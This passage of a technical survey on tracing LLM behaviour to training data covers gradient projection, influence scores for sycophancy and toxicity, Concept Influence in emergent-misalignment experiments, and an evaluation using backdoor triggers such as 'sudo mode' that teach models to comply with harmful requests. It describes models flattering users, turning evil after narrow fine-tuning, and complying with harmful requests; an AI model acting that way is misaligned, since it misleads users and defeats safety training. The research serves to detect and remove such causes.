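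The random signs make the errors cancel on average, as before. The typical error is about the same as for a matrix full of signs, but the errors are less evenly distributed. When two gradients each consist mostly of one large entry, their projected dot product is nearly always accurate, but it is completely wrong if those two entries fall in the same cell.

The cells and signs do not depend on the data, so a developer can add new texts to an index without rebuilding it. *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* (2026) applies a CountSketch to the gradient of the output layer, which turns the model's internal representation into token probabilities.

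*GRASS* (Hu, Melkonian and colleagues, 2025) speeds this up further by discarding most of the gradient before projecting it. For a linear layer, the method might keep 128 randomly chosen inputs and 128 randomly chosen errors, multiply them to build 16,384 entries of the gradient, and then reduce these to 4,096 with a sparse projection. The paper compares this method with LoGra and two simpler ones on GPT-2. The table shows the linear datamodeling score (LDS) for three projection dimensions per layer, and the compression time at the largest.

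| Method | LDS at 256 | LDS at 1,024 | LDS at 4,096 | Time at 4,096 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LoGra | 0.119 | 0.182 | 0.234 | 22 s |
| Sparse projection of inputs and errors | 0.124 | 0.190 | 0.239 | 137 s |
| Random subset of inputs and errors, no projection | 0.103 | 0.148 | 0.239 | 6 s |
| Random subset, then sparse projection | 0.113 | 0.178 | 0.236 | 6 s |

The dimension mattered far more than the type of projection. At 4,096 numbers per layer, keeping a random subset of the gradient worked as well as any other method. This was not true at lower dimensions, or for a Transformer trained on music. With 8,192 numbers in total, that model's LDS was 0.319 for a random subset and 0.386 for a sparse projection.

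On Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, the new method's compression step ran about 2.7 times as fast as LoGra's, but the whole indexing run was only 15% to 18% faster because most of the time goes into running the model to get the inputs and errors.

### Storing a gradient as two short lists

Once the index exists, the slowest part of a search is reading it. In a test on GPT-2 with 1,000 queries, *LoRIF* found that loading stored gradients took 96% of LoGra's 211-second search. LoRIF reduces this time by storing less of each gradient. A passage's gradient for a layer is the sum of hundreds of products of errors and inputs, one for each token. LoRIF approximates this sum with the best-fitting single product of two lists, so it stores 64 + 64 = 128 numbers instead of 64 × 64 = 4,096. This cut the search to 11 seconds. A simplified curvature matrix, which keeps only the steepest directions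 of the stored gradients and relies on damping for the rest, cut it further to 7 seconds.

This loses a lot of detail, but the saved space allows a much larger projection dimension. The table compares LoGra and LoRIF on the fine-tuning data of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters, 2.2 million examples) and the open model Apertus (70 billion parameters, 3.8 million examples). The times are for 1,000 queries.

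| Model | Method | Dimension relative to LoGra | Storage | Search time | Tail-patch score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 | LoGra | 1 | 1.76 TB | 782 s | 0.546 |
| | LoRIF | 1 | 0.09 TB | 36 s | 0.495 |
| | LoRIF | 64 | 0.70 TB | 470 s | 0.986 |
| Apertus | LoGra | 1 | 1.95 TB | 1,088 s | 0.177 |
| | LoRIF | 4 | 0.36 TB | 223 s | 0.262 |
| | LoRIF | 64 | 1.43 TB | 844 s | 0.391 |

At the same dimension as LoGra, LoRIF used a twentieth of the storage on Olmo 3 and scored slightly lower. With 64 times the dimension, it used less than half of LoGra's storage and scored much higher. For a fixed amount of storage, storing a larger projection approximately therefore worked better than storing a smaller one exactly. These tests covered only fine-tuning data, with each example cut to at most 1,024 tokens. A pretraining corpus has hundreds of times as many examples.

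### Why the lemma does not cover an inverted matrix

The Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma applies to dot products and cosines without a curvature correction. Methods such as LoGra and TRAK also build the curvature matrix from compressed gradients and invert it. With damping λ, their score is

(Pq)·((PGPᵀ + λI)⁻¹(Pa))

where G is the full-size curvature matrix and Pᵀ is P with its rows and columns swapped. The lemma says nothing about how close this is to q·((G + λI)⁻¹a), because the projection changes the matrix before the program inverts it.

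The earlier two-parameter example shows what can go wrong. The curvatures are 1 and 100, the query's gradient is (1, 1), and the candidates are u = (1, 0) and w = (0, 2). The table compares the true scores with those from the two possible projections to a single number, all without damping.

| Score | u | w |
|---|---|---|
| True dot product | 1 | 2 |
| Dot product after projection with (1, 1) | 2 | 4 |
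| Dot product after projection with (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |
| True score with the inverse Hessian | 1 | 0.02 |
| Score after projection with (1, 1) | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Score after projection with (1, −1) | 0 | 0 |

The projected dot products average to the true ones, 1 and 2, but the scores computed with an inverted matrix do not average to the true scores. Both projections merge the two directions into one with a curvature of 101, so u loses nearly all its influence and w ranks first. Averaging over many random matrices of this size would not fix the ranking.

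### The dimension needed with a curvature correction

*A Unified Theory of Random Projection for Influence Functions* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) works out how large the projection dimension has to be for scores like these. Without damping, it must be at least the rank of G, the number of independent directions with any curvature. A typical random projection of that size or larger preserves the scores exactly, but a smaller one removes some direction completely, so no guarantee of accuracy relative to the true score is possible. If G comes from the training gradients and the model has more parameters than there are training examples, the rank is usually about the number of examples. For C4, each compressed gradient would then need about 365 million entries.

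Damping makes the problem much easier. The required dimension is then proportional to d/ε², where ε is the acceptable error and d is the effective dimension:

d = Σⱼ hⱼ/(hⱼ + λ)

Here hⱼ is the curvature in direction j. A direction adds almost 1 to the sum if its curvature is much larger than the damping λ, and almost nothing if its curvature is much smaller. In the example with curvatures of 1 and 100, the effective dimension is 2 without damping and exactly 1 with λ = 10. The gap between the rank and the effective dimension could be much bigger in larger models. Suppose a million directions have curvatures 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on. The rank is a million, but the effective dimension is only about 1,570 with λ = 10⁻⁶ and about 157 with λ = 10⁻⁴.

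The shallow directions matter less because the program inverts G + λI, not G. Where the curvature is far below λ, the damping term dominates, so even a large relative error in the curvature barely changes the result. Hu and colleagues also prove that this dimension cannot be reduced in general, because for some matrices a smaller projection with normally distributed entries produces errors of about ε.

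However, the guarantee is weak for ranking because it only limits the error to ε times √(q·(G⁻¹q)) times √(a·(G⁻¹a)), the square roots of the query's and the candidate's undamped influence on themselves. An unusual example can have a large influence on itself and almost none on the query, so its score may still be mostly error.

#### Two-sided projection

Two-sided projection needs a larger total dimension than a single projection. If a layer's curvature matrix is a Kronecker product, as in K-FAC, each of the two small projections needs a number of rows proportional to 1/ε², where ε is the error. The total dimension is the product of the two row counts, so it grows as 1/ε⁴. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as many numbers per gradient, instead of four times as many.

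A simple case without curvature correction shows why. Suppose two tokens have the same inputs to a layer but errors at right angles, so the cosine similarity of their gradients is zero. After an ordinary projection to 4,096 numbers, the measured similarity would typically be off by 1/64, or 0.016. In a 64 × 64 projection, the inputs still match after compression, so only the 64 numbers for the errors can separate the gradients, and the similarity would typically be off by 1/8, or 0.125. If all 16 of TrackStar's groups had this problem and contributed equally, the total would be off by about 0.03, as if the projection dimension were 1,024 instead of 65,536. Passages contain many tokens with different inputs, so the real loss of accuracy should be smaller.

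#### Queries outside the span of the training gradients

The training gradients span only part of the parameter space, and the gradient of a query the model never trained on can lie partly outside that span. The part outside doesn't affect any training example's true score, but a random projection mixes it with the rest of the gradient, which adds an error that Hu and colleagues call leakage.

The leakage is inversely proportional to the square root of the projection dimension, but it can be large if the damping is small. The guarantee on leakage again requires a dimension proportional to the rank of G, so the more encouraging result for damped scores does not fully extend to new queries. It also does not extend to candidate texts that the model has not trained on if their gradients lie outside the span too.

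### Choosing the damping and the dimension

Heavy damping makes the projected score a very accurate copy of the full one, but the full score may then be a poor guide to what the training data did. Hu and colleagues therefore recommend choosing the two settings in this order:

1. Use a large projection dimension and try several values of λ on a small validation set. Keep the one that does best on the measure that matters, such as the LDS.
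2. Compute the effective dimension for that λ, and set the projection dimension to C times this number. In their experiments, a value of C between 10 and 100 was enough.

By this rule, a projection dimension of 65,536 would suffice for an effective dimension somewhere between 650 and 6,500.

The experiments used only small image models, each trained on 5,000 images: two classifiers for handwritten digits and a ResNet-9 that separates two classes of photographs. The error began to fall as predicted once the projection dimension reached about the effective dimension, and leakage also shrank quickly. Moderate damping usually gave the best LDS. It is not known whether the same values of C would work for language models, and for large ones the first step would have to use a measure that needs less compute than the LDS, such as the tail-patch score.

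The theory also does not cover EK-FAC, whose corrected eigenvalues break the structure that the proofs rely on. More fundamentally, it compares projected scores only with unprojected ones. Damping makes projection safe by reducing the role of shallow directions, but Wang and colleagues found that these directions improve the LDS. Hu and colleagues acknowledge this tension but do not resolve it.

### What happens as the dimension grows

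Chang and colleagues varied TrackStar's projection dimension for models with 154 million, 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They measured how well TrackStar found sentences that state a fact and how much the top-ranked sentences changed the model. Both measures had begun to level off at around 65,536 dimensions for the two smaller models but were still rising for the largest. The researchers stopped there only because they lacked the memory for a larger index, so the published results for the 8-billion-parameter model are probably worse than the method could achieve.

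The error in the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma does not depend on the number of parameters, so the lemma does not explain why a larger model should need a larger dimension. Chang and colleagues suggest that facts about very many people and places are hard to compress, and that other tasks may need fewer dimensions. Perhaps larger models also store different facts in more distinct directions, which would make the relevant cosines smaller and harder to distinguish from noise.

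*LoRIF* found no plateau in LoGra's LDS, even on GPT-2. Quadrupling the dimension raised the LDS from 0.137 to 0.214, and quadrupling it again raised it to 0.312. EK-FAC, which does not compress the gradients, reached 0.394 but took 20 hours, compared with three and a half minutes for LoGra.

Park and colleagues found that TRAK's accuracy can fall if the projection dimension is too high. Hu and colleagues cite later work that attributes this to the interaction between dimension and damping. A higher dimension can keep more of the shallow directions, and the inverse magnifies the errors in them if there is too little damping.

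### Choosing parts of the model instead

Random projection treats all parts of a gradient alike. *Select or Project?* (Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) tested whether it is better to instead keep the full gradients of a few well-chosen weight matrices and drop the rest. The experiment used a model with 1.2 billion parameters and 988 prompt-answer pairs from its fine-tuning data. Another model paraphrased each pair, and a method succeeded if the paraphrase's gradient had a higher cosine similarity with the original's gradient than with those of four similarly worded examples. Guessing would succeed 20% of the time.

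Comparing full gradients identified the original for 99.3% of the paraphrases. The researchers then built a subset of the model's 113 weight matrices, adding whichever matrix most improved the result at each step. The subset reached 99.8% with less than 5% of the parameters. In a harder version, they paraphrased only the prompt and let the fine-tuned model write a new answer. Full gradients identified the original only 21.8% of the time in this version, and the best subset did so about 36% of the time.

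As theory predicts, random projection reproduced the full gradient's cosines almost perfectly with 1% as many numbers. It therefore also reproduced the full gradient's failures on the harder test. The subset did better because it left out matrices that were uninformative for this task, such as those that compute the attention layers' values.

The evidence for choosing components is weaker than it appears. The difference between 99.3% and 99.8% is about five examples out of 988. Hinterleitner and colleagues also don't describe testing the chosen subset on separate examples, so part of the improvement, especially on the harder test, may come from fitting the selection to the test. Finding the original of a paraphrase also doesn't show that the original influenced the model most. Checking that would require retraining.

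They also report that choosing components took about 4 hours, while the projections took more than 900. But they projected each gradient to at least 12 million numbers, nearly 200 times as many as TrackStar uses, and did not use a two-sided projection. Selection was also fast partly because each query had only five candidates, so the program could compute their gradients, save the dot products and discard the gradients. To search a whole corpus, it would have to store the chosen components for every passage, and even 5% of 1.2 billion parameters takes up 240 megabytes per passage.

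### The full procedure: index once, query many times

The following procedure combines the parts described so far, using TrackStar's settings for English C4 as the example.

**Build the index**

1. Choose one checkpoint of the model and the layers to include. Draw the random projection matrices and save them, because every later query needs the same ones.
2. Compute the gradient of each candidate passage and divide it by √V, as in TrackStar's formula.
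3. Project the result on both sides, and store the 65,536 numbers with a label for the passage. Storing them before scaling keeps the information about their lengths.
4. Compute the curvature matrix R from the stored vectors, separately for each of the 16 groups of layers. Each matrix has 4,096 rows and columns. If the method uses damping, add it here.
5. Multiply every stored vector by R^(−1/2) and scale it to length one. TrackStar's R also depends on the set of queries, so a new kind of query means repeating this step, but not the much slower computation of the gradients.

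**Answer a query**

6. Compute the query's gradient at the same checkpoint, and apply the same division, projection, multiplication by R^(−1/2) and scaling.
7. Take the dot product of the query's vector with every vector in the index and keep the highest. For one query, this is about 24 trillion multiplications, which a modern chip can do in under a second. Reading 96 terabytes at 10 gigabytes per second takes more than two and a half hours, so it pays to process many queries in each pass.
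8. Compare the top scores with the level expected by chance, about 0.025 for this index. For scores near that level, recompute the candidates' full gradients or repeat the search with a different random projection.

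## The target: turning a behaviour into a quantity with a gradient

The influence formula estimates the change in a number, so a researcher who wants to know where a model learned to flatter its users must first choose a number to represent flattery. The researcher can search an index of training gradients with any number that has a gradient, but different choices can rank different training texts highest.

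*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) defines sycophancy as a language model's tendency to flatter users and affirm their beliefs. Suppose a user writes, "I teach geography, and I'm sure Sydney is the capital of Australia. Do you agree?" A sycophantic reply would be "Yes, it's Sydney", and an honest one would be "No, it's Canberra".

### One reply, or the difference between two

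The log-probability of the sycophantic reply is the obvious target quantity, but it does not isolate sycophancy. Training can raise it by making the model more agreeable, but also by making it more likely to mention Australian cities or by teaching it that Sydney is the capital.

A contrastive target subtracts the log-probability of the honest reply from that of the sycophantic one. A travel guide that raises both log-probabilities by the same amount then scores zero. A quiz page that wrongly gives Sydney as Australia's capital still scores highly, although it has nothing to do with flattery.

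*THESIS-MoE* (2026), a paper on steering models away from sycophancy, uses a stricter definition, under which agreement is sycophantic only if the model would answer differently without hearing the user's belief. The paper therefore compares each question with and without that belief. The same idea works for influence scores. The target is then the contrast for the original prompt minus the contrast for a plain "What is the capital of Australia?"

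The table applies these targets to a model with three parameters, which control how readily the model agrees with users, how often it mentions Australian cities, and how strongly it favours Sydney over Canberra as the capital. The brackets in the top row show how a training step on each text moves the parameters. Each score is the dot product of that movement with the target's gradient.

| Target quantity | Gradient | Flattering chat (2, 0, 0) | Travel guide (0, 2, 0) | Wrong quiz page (0, 1, 3) |
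|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophantic reply | (1, 4, 1) | 2 | 8 | 7 |
| Sycophantic minus honest reply | (2, 0, 2) | 4 | 0 | 6 |
| The same difference, minus its value without the user's belief | (2, 0, 0) | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Each target ranks a different text first, and only the last one ranks the flattering chat first. A contrast mattered less for facts and two of the grammatical patterns that Sindlinger and colleagues tested, where the correct sentence alone gave a fairly similar ranking.

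### Averaging over many prompts

A researcher can also average the gradients of sycophantic replies to many prompts. If only one of 100 prompts is about Australia, the first gradient in the table shrinks to about (1, 0.04, 0.01). The flattering chat still scores 2, while the travel guide scores 0.08 and the quiz page 0.07. The averaged gradient requires only one search, because its dot product with a training example's gradient equals the average of the separate dot products.

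Averaging keeps what the prompts have in common, such as their format. *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods* (2026) measured how format affects gradients, using seven answer formats and eight models. Gradients from different tasks were similar when the answer format was the same, while gradients from the same task had a cosine near zero when the formats differed. So if every sycophancy prompt is a multiple-choice question, the target also measures how readily the model answers multiple-choice questions.

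In *IF-GUIDE*, Coalson, Bae and colleagues (2025) tested an averaged target by retraining. They wanted to find the training text that leads a model to write toxic completions. The model's own completions contained too little toxicity, and too few kinds of it, so they used a public collection of prompts and completions, keeping those a classifier rated as toxic. They trained a model with 160 million parameters on a billion tokens of web text, scored the training examples with EK-FAC, removed the top-ranked ones and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33%, but made the model clearly worse at predicting ordinary text.

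The top-ranked documents often contained many harmless tokens, such as punctuation and the word "the", that also appear in toxic completions. Coalson and colleagues therefore subtracted the average gradient of non-toxic completions. Averaging reduces the effect of any single query's subject, and subtraction removes what toxic and non-toxic completions share. Any other difference between the two collections, such as subject or slang, still affects the score.

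Subtracting averages also brings the target closer to what researchers usually measure, which is how often a model misbehaves. For a single prompt, let P be the probability of a sycophantic reply. Its gradient is

P(1 − P)·(g_s − g_o)

where g_s is the average gradient of the log-probability over sycophantic replies, and g_o is the average over all other replies. Both averages weight each reply by its probability. The difference between the averages therefore points in exactly the direction that raises the rate fastest, provided the replies come from the model itself. For replies from a public collection, this is only approximate.

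### The strength of an internal direction

A trait can also correspond to a direction in a model's activations, the lists of numbers that its layers compute. To find one for sycophancy, Yang and colleagues took 450 multiple-choice questions in which a user states an opinion. They ran the model on each question twice, once with the answer that agrees with the user and once with the other answer. They then averaged the difference between the two runs' activations at the answer token to get a vector v.

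They tested v by adding a multiple of it to the activations while the model wrote replies to 20 new prompts. A judge model's average sycophancy rating, out of 100, rose from 23 to 50 for SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters) and from 22 to 42 for Tülu 3 (8 billion). For Olmo 3 (7 billion), adding v barely changed the rating, from 27 to 28, but subtracting v lowered it to 16.

They then scored samples of the models' training texts by v·(r − μ), where r is a text's average activation and μ is the average of r over all texts. They did not use cosine similarity because it would favour short texts with small activations. For all three models, the four highest-scoring datasets came from supervised fine-tuning on questions and answers, not from training on preferences between replies, which earlier work usually blames for sycophancy.

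But high-scoring texts tended to be subjective, to describe named people and to contain words such as "glad", "pleased" and "fun". The direction therefore seems to measure a cheerful, personal tone as well as sycophancy. Yang and colleagues treat the scores as suggestive, not causal. *Detecting and Controlling Sycophancy with Cascading Linear Features* (2026) also lists verbosity, politeness and positivity as traits that researchers could mistake for sycophancy.

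Better examples can rule out some of these mistakes. In the data for *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a professor states a belief and asks the model for its view. In 29% of the non-sycophantic examples, the professor is right and the model honestly agrees, so a direction that only detects agreement would misclassify those examples.

### Concept Influence

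A text's activations show whether the model represents it similarly to the trait, but not how training on it would change the model. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) instead puts the direction into the influence formula. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had similarly used TRAK on image classifiers to trace the output of a probe, a simple classifier that takes a layer's activations as input.

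In Concept Influence, the target quantity is v·r(x), where r(x) is the layer's activations on a query x. The score is

−∇(v·r(x))·(H⁻¹a)

where ∇ means the gradient with respect to the parameters and a is the gradient of the candidate's loss, as before. The minus sign is there because training moves the parameters against a. The method still needs a query, but the query no longer has to contain the exact words whose probability matters.

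Kowal and colleagues derive two cheaper scores from this formula.

1. Replace the Hessian with the identity, which leaves −∇(v·r(x))·a.
2. Split both gradients at the layer. Let Jₓ and J_z be the derivatives of the query's and the candidate's activations with respect to the parameters, and let b be the gradient of the candidate's loss with respect to its own activations. The score becomes −v·(JₓJ_zᵀb).
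3. Replace JₓJ_zᵀ with the identity. The result, −v·b, measures how far training would push the candidate's own activations along v.
4. Replace −b with a difference that is easier to compute: the activations on the training answer minus those on the answer the model would give by itself. The dot product of v with this difference is called the projection difference.
5. Leave out the model's own answer. This gives the vector filter, the dot product of v with the activations on the training answer. It is the score that Yang and colleagues used, apart from their subtraction of μ.

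These steps assume more than Kowal and colleagues suggest by calling them first-order approximations. Step 3 removes the query from the score, on the assumption that a change in the candidate's activations carries over unchanged to the query's. Step 4 makes a plausible substitution without deriving it. After step 5, a flattering answer that the model would have written anyway can score as highly as one that would teach it something new.

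#### Retraining on the selected examples

To test the scores, Kowal and colleagues used emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3.1 (8 billion) on four datasets: biased political opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and wrong solutions to school maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. A judge model rated the fine-tuned models' replies from 0 to 100 for how evil or sycophantic they were.

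The queries were the replies with the highest ratings. The researchers ranked the training examples with standard influence functions, Concept Influence, the projection difference and the vector filter. They then retrained the model either without the top-ranked examples or on those examples alone.

For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence did best on all four datasets. Training on the full insecure code dataset gave an evil score of about 1%, while training on a small subset with high influence scores gave about ten times that. A dataset with a weak average effect can therefore still contain a few harmful examples. But half the full dataset was harmless code, so leaving that half out could explain some of the increase.

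The scores that need less compute did well on opinions and medical advice, whose harmful answers are closest to the trait itself. The vector filter sometimes failed completely on the mathematics data. For sycophancy in Qwen, the projection difference was the best method on opinions and medical advice. In Llama, standard influence functions did worse than the methods based on v for both traits.

Concept Influence and standard influence functions use the same candidate gradients and EK-FAC curvature matrix, but their scores correlated at only 0.37 to 0.45 on three of the four datasets. Changing the target alone therefore reordered much of the ranking of training examples. In one case, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge by recommending a weapon, and also mentioned identity checks and free-speech law. Standard influence functions traced the reply to groups of training texts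 about legal terms, tax relief and cooking, while Concept Influence traced it to texts about slavery, conspiracy theories and crime.

Concept Influence takes about as long as standard influence functions. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,170 seconds with Concept Influence, 1,161 with standard influence functions, 142 with the projection difference and 57 with the vector filter. The first two timings exclude preparing the inverse Hessian.

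Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) tested a low-compute, direction-based score on a behaviour that nobody had planted. During preference training, Olmo 2 (7 billion parameters) began to comply with some harmful requests it had previously refused, if the requests came with an instruction such as a word limit. The researchers averaged the difference in activations between the new, compliant replies and the old refusals over 150 prompts. They scored each training pair by the cosine similarity between this average and the difference in activations between the pair's accepted and rejected replies.

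Removing the top 30,000 of 378,000 pairs and retraining cut harmful replies by 63%. A version of LESS and a judge model achieved smaller reductions, though both did better when the researchers removed the fewest pairs. Scoring the data with the direction cost about $30, not counting the work of building the direction, compared with $320 for LESS and $500 for the judge.

### Pooling documents into categories

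A researcher must also choose whether to score candidate training text as single documents or as whole categories. Scores for single documents are noisy. *Small edits, large models* (2026), a study of how Wikipedia articles shape models' values, repeated its fine-tuning with five random orders of the data. It treats a document's rank as meaningful only if a substantial share of the runs reproduce it.

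Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Social Reasoning Come From?*, judged single-document scores too noisy to show which parts of a corpus support an ability. They sorted web pages from the pretraining data of Olmo 3 (7 billion parameters) into 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 bins, and took up to 10,000 documents from each. They scored these 5.7 million documents with TrackStar, using questions from four benchmarks as queries. A bin's score for a benchmark is

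(1/|D|)·Σ_d (1/|Q|)·Σ_q s(d, q)

where D is the set of documents in the bin, Q is the set of questions and s(d, q) is the score of document d for question q. If the errors are independent, averaging 10,000 documents makes the typical error 100 times smaller. Errors that the whole bin shares, such as a format that happens to match the questions, do not shrink. And since TrackStar's scores are cosines, a bin's average does not show how much the whole bin changed the model.

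Documentation scored highest for the three benchmarks on science reasoning and school and university subjects. Customer support, literature and social life scored highly only for SocialIQA, which tests reasoning about everyday social situations. Its top bin, customer-support pages about literature, scored 16 standard deviations above the average bin. This combination is so odd that the bin may contain few documents, which would make its average less reliable.

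Matlin and colleagues checked the scores by unlearning, which means training a model further so that it forgets chosen documents. For each of the 24 topics, they made the base model forget the 200 documents with the highest scores for a benchmark and measured how far accuracy fell. They compared this with the drop from forgetting 200 random documents on the same topic, and repeated the test with three random seeds.

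| Benchmark | Accuracy before unlearning | Median extra loss from forgetting high-scoring documents | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.6 points | 1.3 to 2.2 |
| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.2 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge (science reasoning) | 83.4% | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

Only SocialIQA shows a clear effect in the expected direction, and it is small. On ARC-Challenge, forgetting the high-scoring documents did slightly less damage than forgetting random ones. As another control, runs that forgot 2,000 documents each included random documents from the whole corpus. Forgetting these did about as much damage as forgetting a typical topic, and more on ARC-Challenge.

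The test also does not check the pooling, because it compares high-scoring documents with random ones within a topic. The SocialIQA result therefore supports the single-document scores that Matlin and colleagues considered too noisy. They leave unlearning whole bins to future work. The project used about 37,000 hours on Nvidia H200 chips or their equivalent.

### Scores for single tokens

A whole document can also be too large a unit. Suppose an assistant in a training conversation first praises a user's wrong answer and then corrects it. If the praise contributes +6 to the sycophancy score and the correction −5, the conversation scores only +1. The loss of a passage is the sum of its tokens' losses, so its influence score is also a sum:

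q·(H⁻¹a) = Σⱼ q·(H⁻¹aⱼ)

where aⱼ is the gradient of the loss on token j, given the text before it. A program can therefore report the +6 and the −5 separately.

Coalson and colleagues combined token scores with their toxic-minus-safe target. They ranked documents by how many tokens scored in the top 1% and how high those scores were, because taking the highest-scoring tokens had not worked well in early experiments. They went down this list selecting these top-scoring tokens and their immediate neighbours, up to 2% of all the training tokens. They then trained a new model with a penalty for giving the selected tokens a high probability.

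The model with 160 million parameters generated 25 completions per prompt, and the toxicity of the most toxic one was averaged across prompts. The penalty based on token scores lowered this average from 0.56 to 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, while removing the examples that a toxicity classifier flagged lowered it only to 0.34. The comparison does not show how much of the difference comes from the token scores, because a penalty is a stronger intervention than removal.

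### Scoring text before training on it

Candidates can come from outside the training set, so a developer can also use influence scores to check new fine-tuning data for sycophancy before training on it.

Kowal and colleagues tried this kind of filtering on OASST1, a public collection of conversations that people wrote to train assistants. Fine-tuning a 7-billion-parameter model on all the English conversations raised its instruction-following score from 38 to 67, but raised its evil score from about 0.5 to 2.3. Training on only the 5% that the vector filter rated safest gave the same instruction-following score and an evil score of 0.8. The vector filter needs the least compute of the methods and did best, although some of the difference may come from training on less data.

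The model that computes the scores can be smaller than the one trained on the data. Coalson and colleagues selected toxic tokens with one model and trained others of up to about a billion parameters to avoid them. The choice of scoring model changed the toxicity measure by at most 0.044. Scoring a billion tokens with the 160-million-parameter model took 7.5 hours on one Nvidia H100.

Predicting the effect of a whole fine-tuning run is harder than predicting the effect of one small step, because the gradients change as the model learns. LESS, for example, worked better after a brief training run on some of the candidate examples.

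*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues for using attribution to choose pretraining data. But it warns that neither scores for a single benchmark nor an unlearning test can show that adding more of a certain kind of text will help. A benchmark measures only part of an ability, and a behaviour suppressed by unlearning can return after training on unrelated facts. Attribution is also limited when a model scores close to chance on a benchmark, as it often does for abilities that a developer wants to add.

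## Testing the scores against retraining

Filtering and unlearning show how removing high-scoring text changes a model. A change doesn't prove that the scores were right, because removing the same amount of random text also changes the model, and so does retraining it on exactly the same data.

### What a fair test needs

A fair test uses a behaviour whose cause the researcher already knows. For example, a researcher can add 20 harmful conversations to harmless fine-tuning data and check whether they rank near the top by score. When the cause is unknown, it is hard to tell whether a surprising text at the top of the ranking contributed to the behaviour or was ranked there by mistake.

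To check that a behaviour depends on the training examples thought to cause it, the researcher must then train a model without them. Sometimes the behaviour still appears. For example, a model can work out a grammatical rule from related sentences even without those that illustrate it most obviously.

A test that removes the highest-scoring examples needs a comparison model trained with the same number of random examples removed. In one experiment described below, removing a random fifth of the fine-tuning data raised an attack's success rate from 47.7% to 52.0%. Each version needs several training runs with different seeds, the numbers that determine a run's random choices, such as the order of the batches.

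None of the next three studies meets all of these conditions.

### An early negative result

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, fine-tuned two 7-billion-parameter chat models, Llama 2 and Mistral, with LoRA. They then tested influence scores on three tasks:

- **Harmful data.** The training set mixed 20 harmful requests and compliant answers with 20, 60 or 230 harmless instructions. The scores had to trace a harmful reply to the harmful examples.
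- **Classes.** The training set had 1,000 examples, sorted into five emotions, ten grammatical transformations or ten kinds of arithmetic problem. The scores had to trace a query to examples of the same class.
- **Backdoors.** Some training instructions ended in a trigger phrase such as "sudo mode", which taught the model to comply with harmful requests. The scores had to find the examples with the query's trigger.

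The experiment compared the gradient dot product, the iterative solver LiSSA, and DataInf, a fast approximation of the inverse Hessian. The baseline, RepSim, compares the model's internal representations of the texts instead of gradients. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for Llama 2.

| Task | Dot product | LiSSA | DataInf | RepSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 harmful examples among 40 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 92.5 | 97.5 |
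| 20 harmful examples among 80 | 29.2 | 40.8 | 52.5 | 97.5 |
| 20 harmful examples among 250 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 7.3 | 97.7 |
| Emotions | 26.7 | 27.2 | 33.2 | 88.5 |
| Grammatical transformations | 14.0 | 15.0 | 39.0 | 100 |
| Arithmetic problems | 98.0 | 98.0 | 99.0 | 100 |
| One trigger | 72.0 | 72.0 | 73.0 | 100 |
| Five triggers | 42.6 | 42.6 | 26.0 | 100 |

The accuracy in the third row, 0.1%, is worse than guessing, which would be right 8% of the time. Random error alone would not make it that low, so some harmless examples must have outranked the harmful ones for nearly every query. This may be because Li and colleagues' formulas do not scale the gradients to length one, so a few harmless examples with long gradients could have come first every time.

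In the harmful-data task, the cause of the model's behaviour is well established. Llama 2 complied with 0.48% of harmful requests after fine-tuning on harmless data alone, and with 90.48% after fine-tuning on a mixture of harmless and harmful data. The class task is a weaker test because Li and colleagues assume that the most influential examples belong to the query's class. A sad sentence in the training data might also teach the model how to answer a question about a joyful one. RepSim has an advantage on this task, since texts of the same class tend to have similar representations whether or not they influenced the answer.

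They checked the class results by fine-tuning new models on the examples each method selected. For emotions and grammatical transformations, RepSim's selections produced better models than the influence scores' selections. For arithmetic, all the selections did about as well as the full training set. But they did not compare the selections with random subsets of the same size.

### How the three explanations have held up

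Li and colleagues first blame the approximation of the inverse Hessian. If the Hessian H has low rank, they argue, the damped inverse (H + λI)⁻¹ is close to I/λ, with an error of about ‖H‖/λ², where ‖H‖ measures the size of H. The influence score would then be roughly the dot product multiplied by a constant. LiSSA's results were indeed almost the same as the dot product's.

However, the argument only works if every curvature is far below the damping, λ. In a direction with curvature h, the damped inverse is 1/(h + λ), which is smaller than 1/λ by h/(λ(h + λ)). With λ = 0.1 and h = 10, the damped inverse is about 0.1, while 1/λ is 10. A low rank means that there are few directions with high curvature, but ordinary training text has its largest gradients in those directions. Later work by Hong and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues supports the more general claim that a poor approximation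 makes the scores less accurate. It also shows that a better curvature matrix can help, which would be impossible if damping always cancelled the correction.

The next explanation is that nobody can be sure when fine-tuning has converged. Li and colleagues scored the data at checkpoints throughout fine-tuning and found that the gradient methods' accuracy was low and unstable, while RepSim's stayed high. This explanation has the most support, since Bae and colleagues measured a large gap due to incomplete training, and LESS selected better data with four checkpoints than with one.

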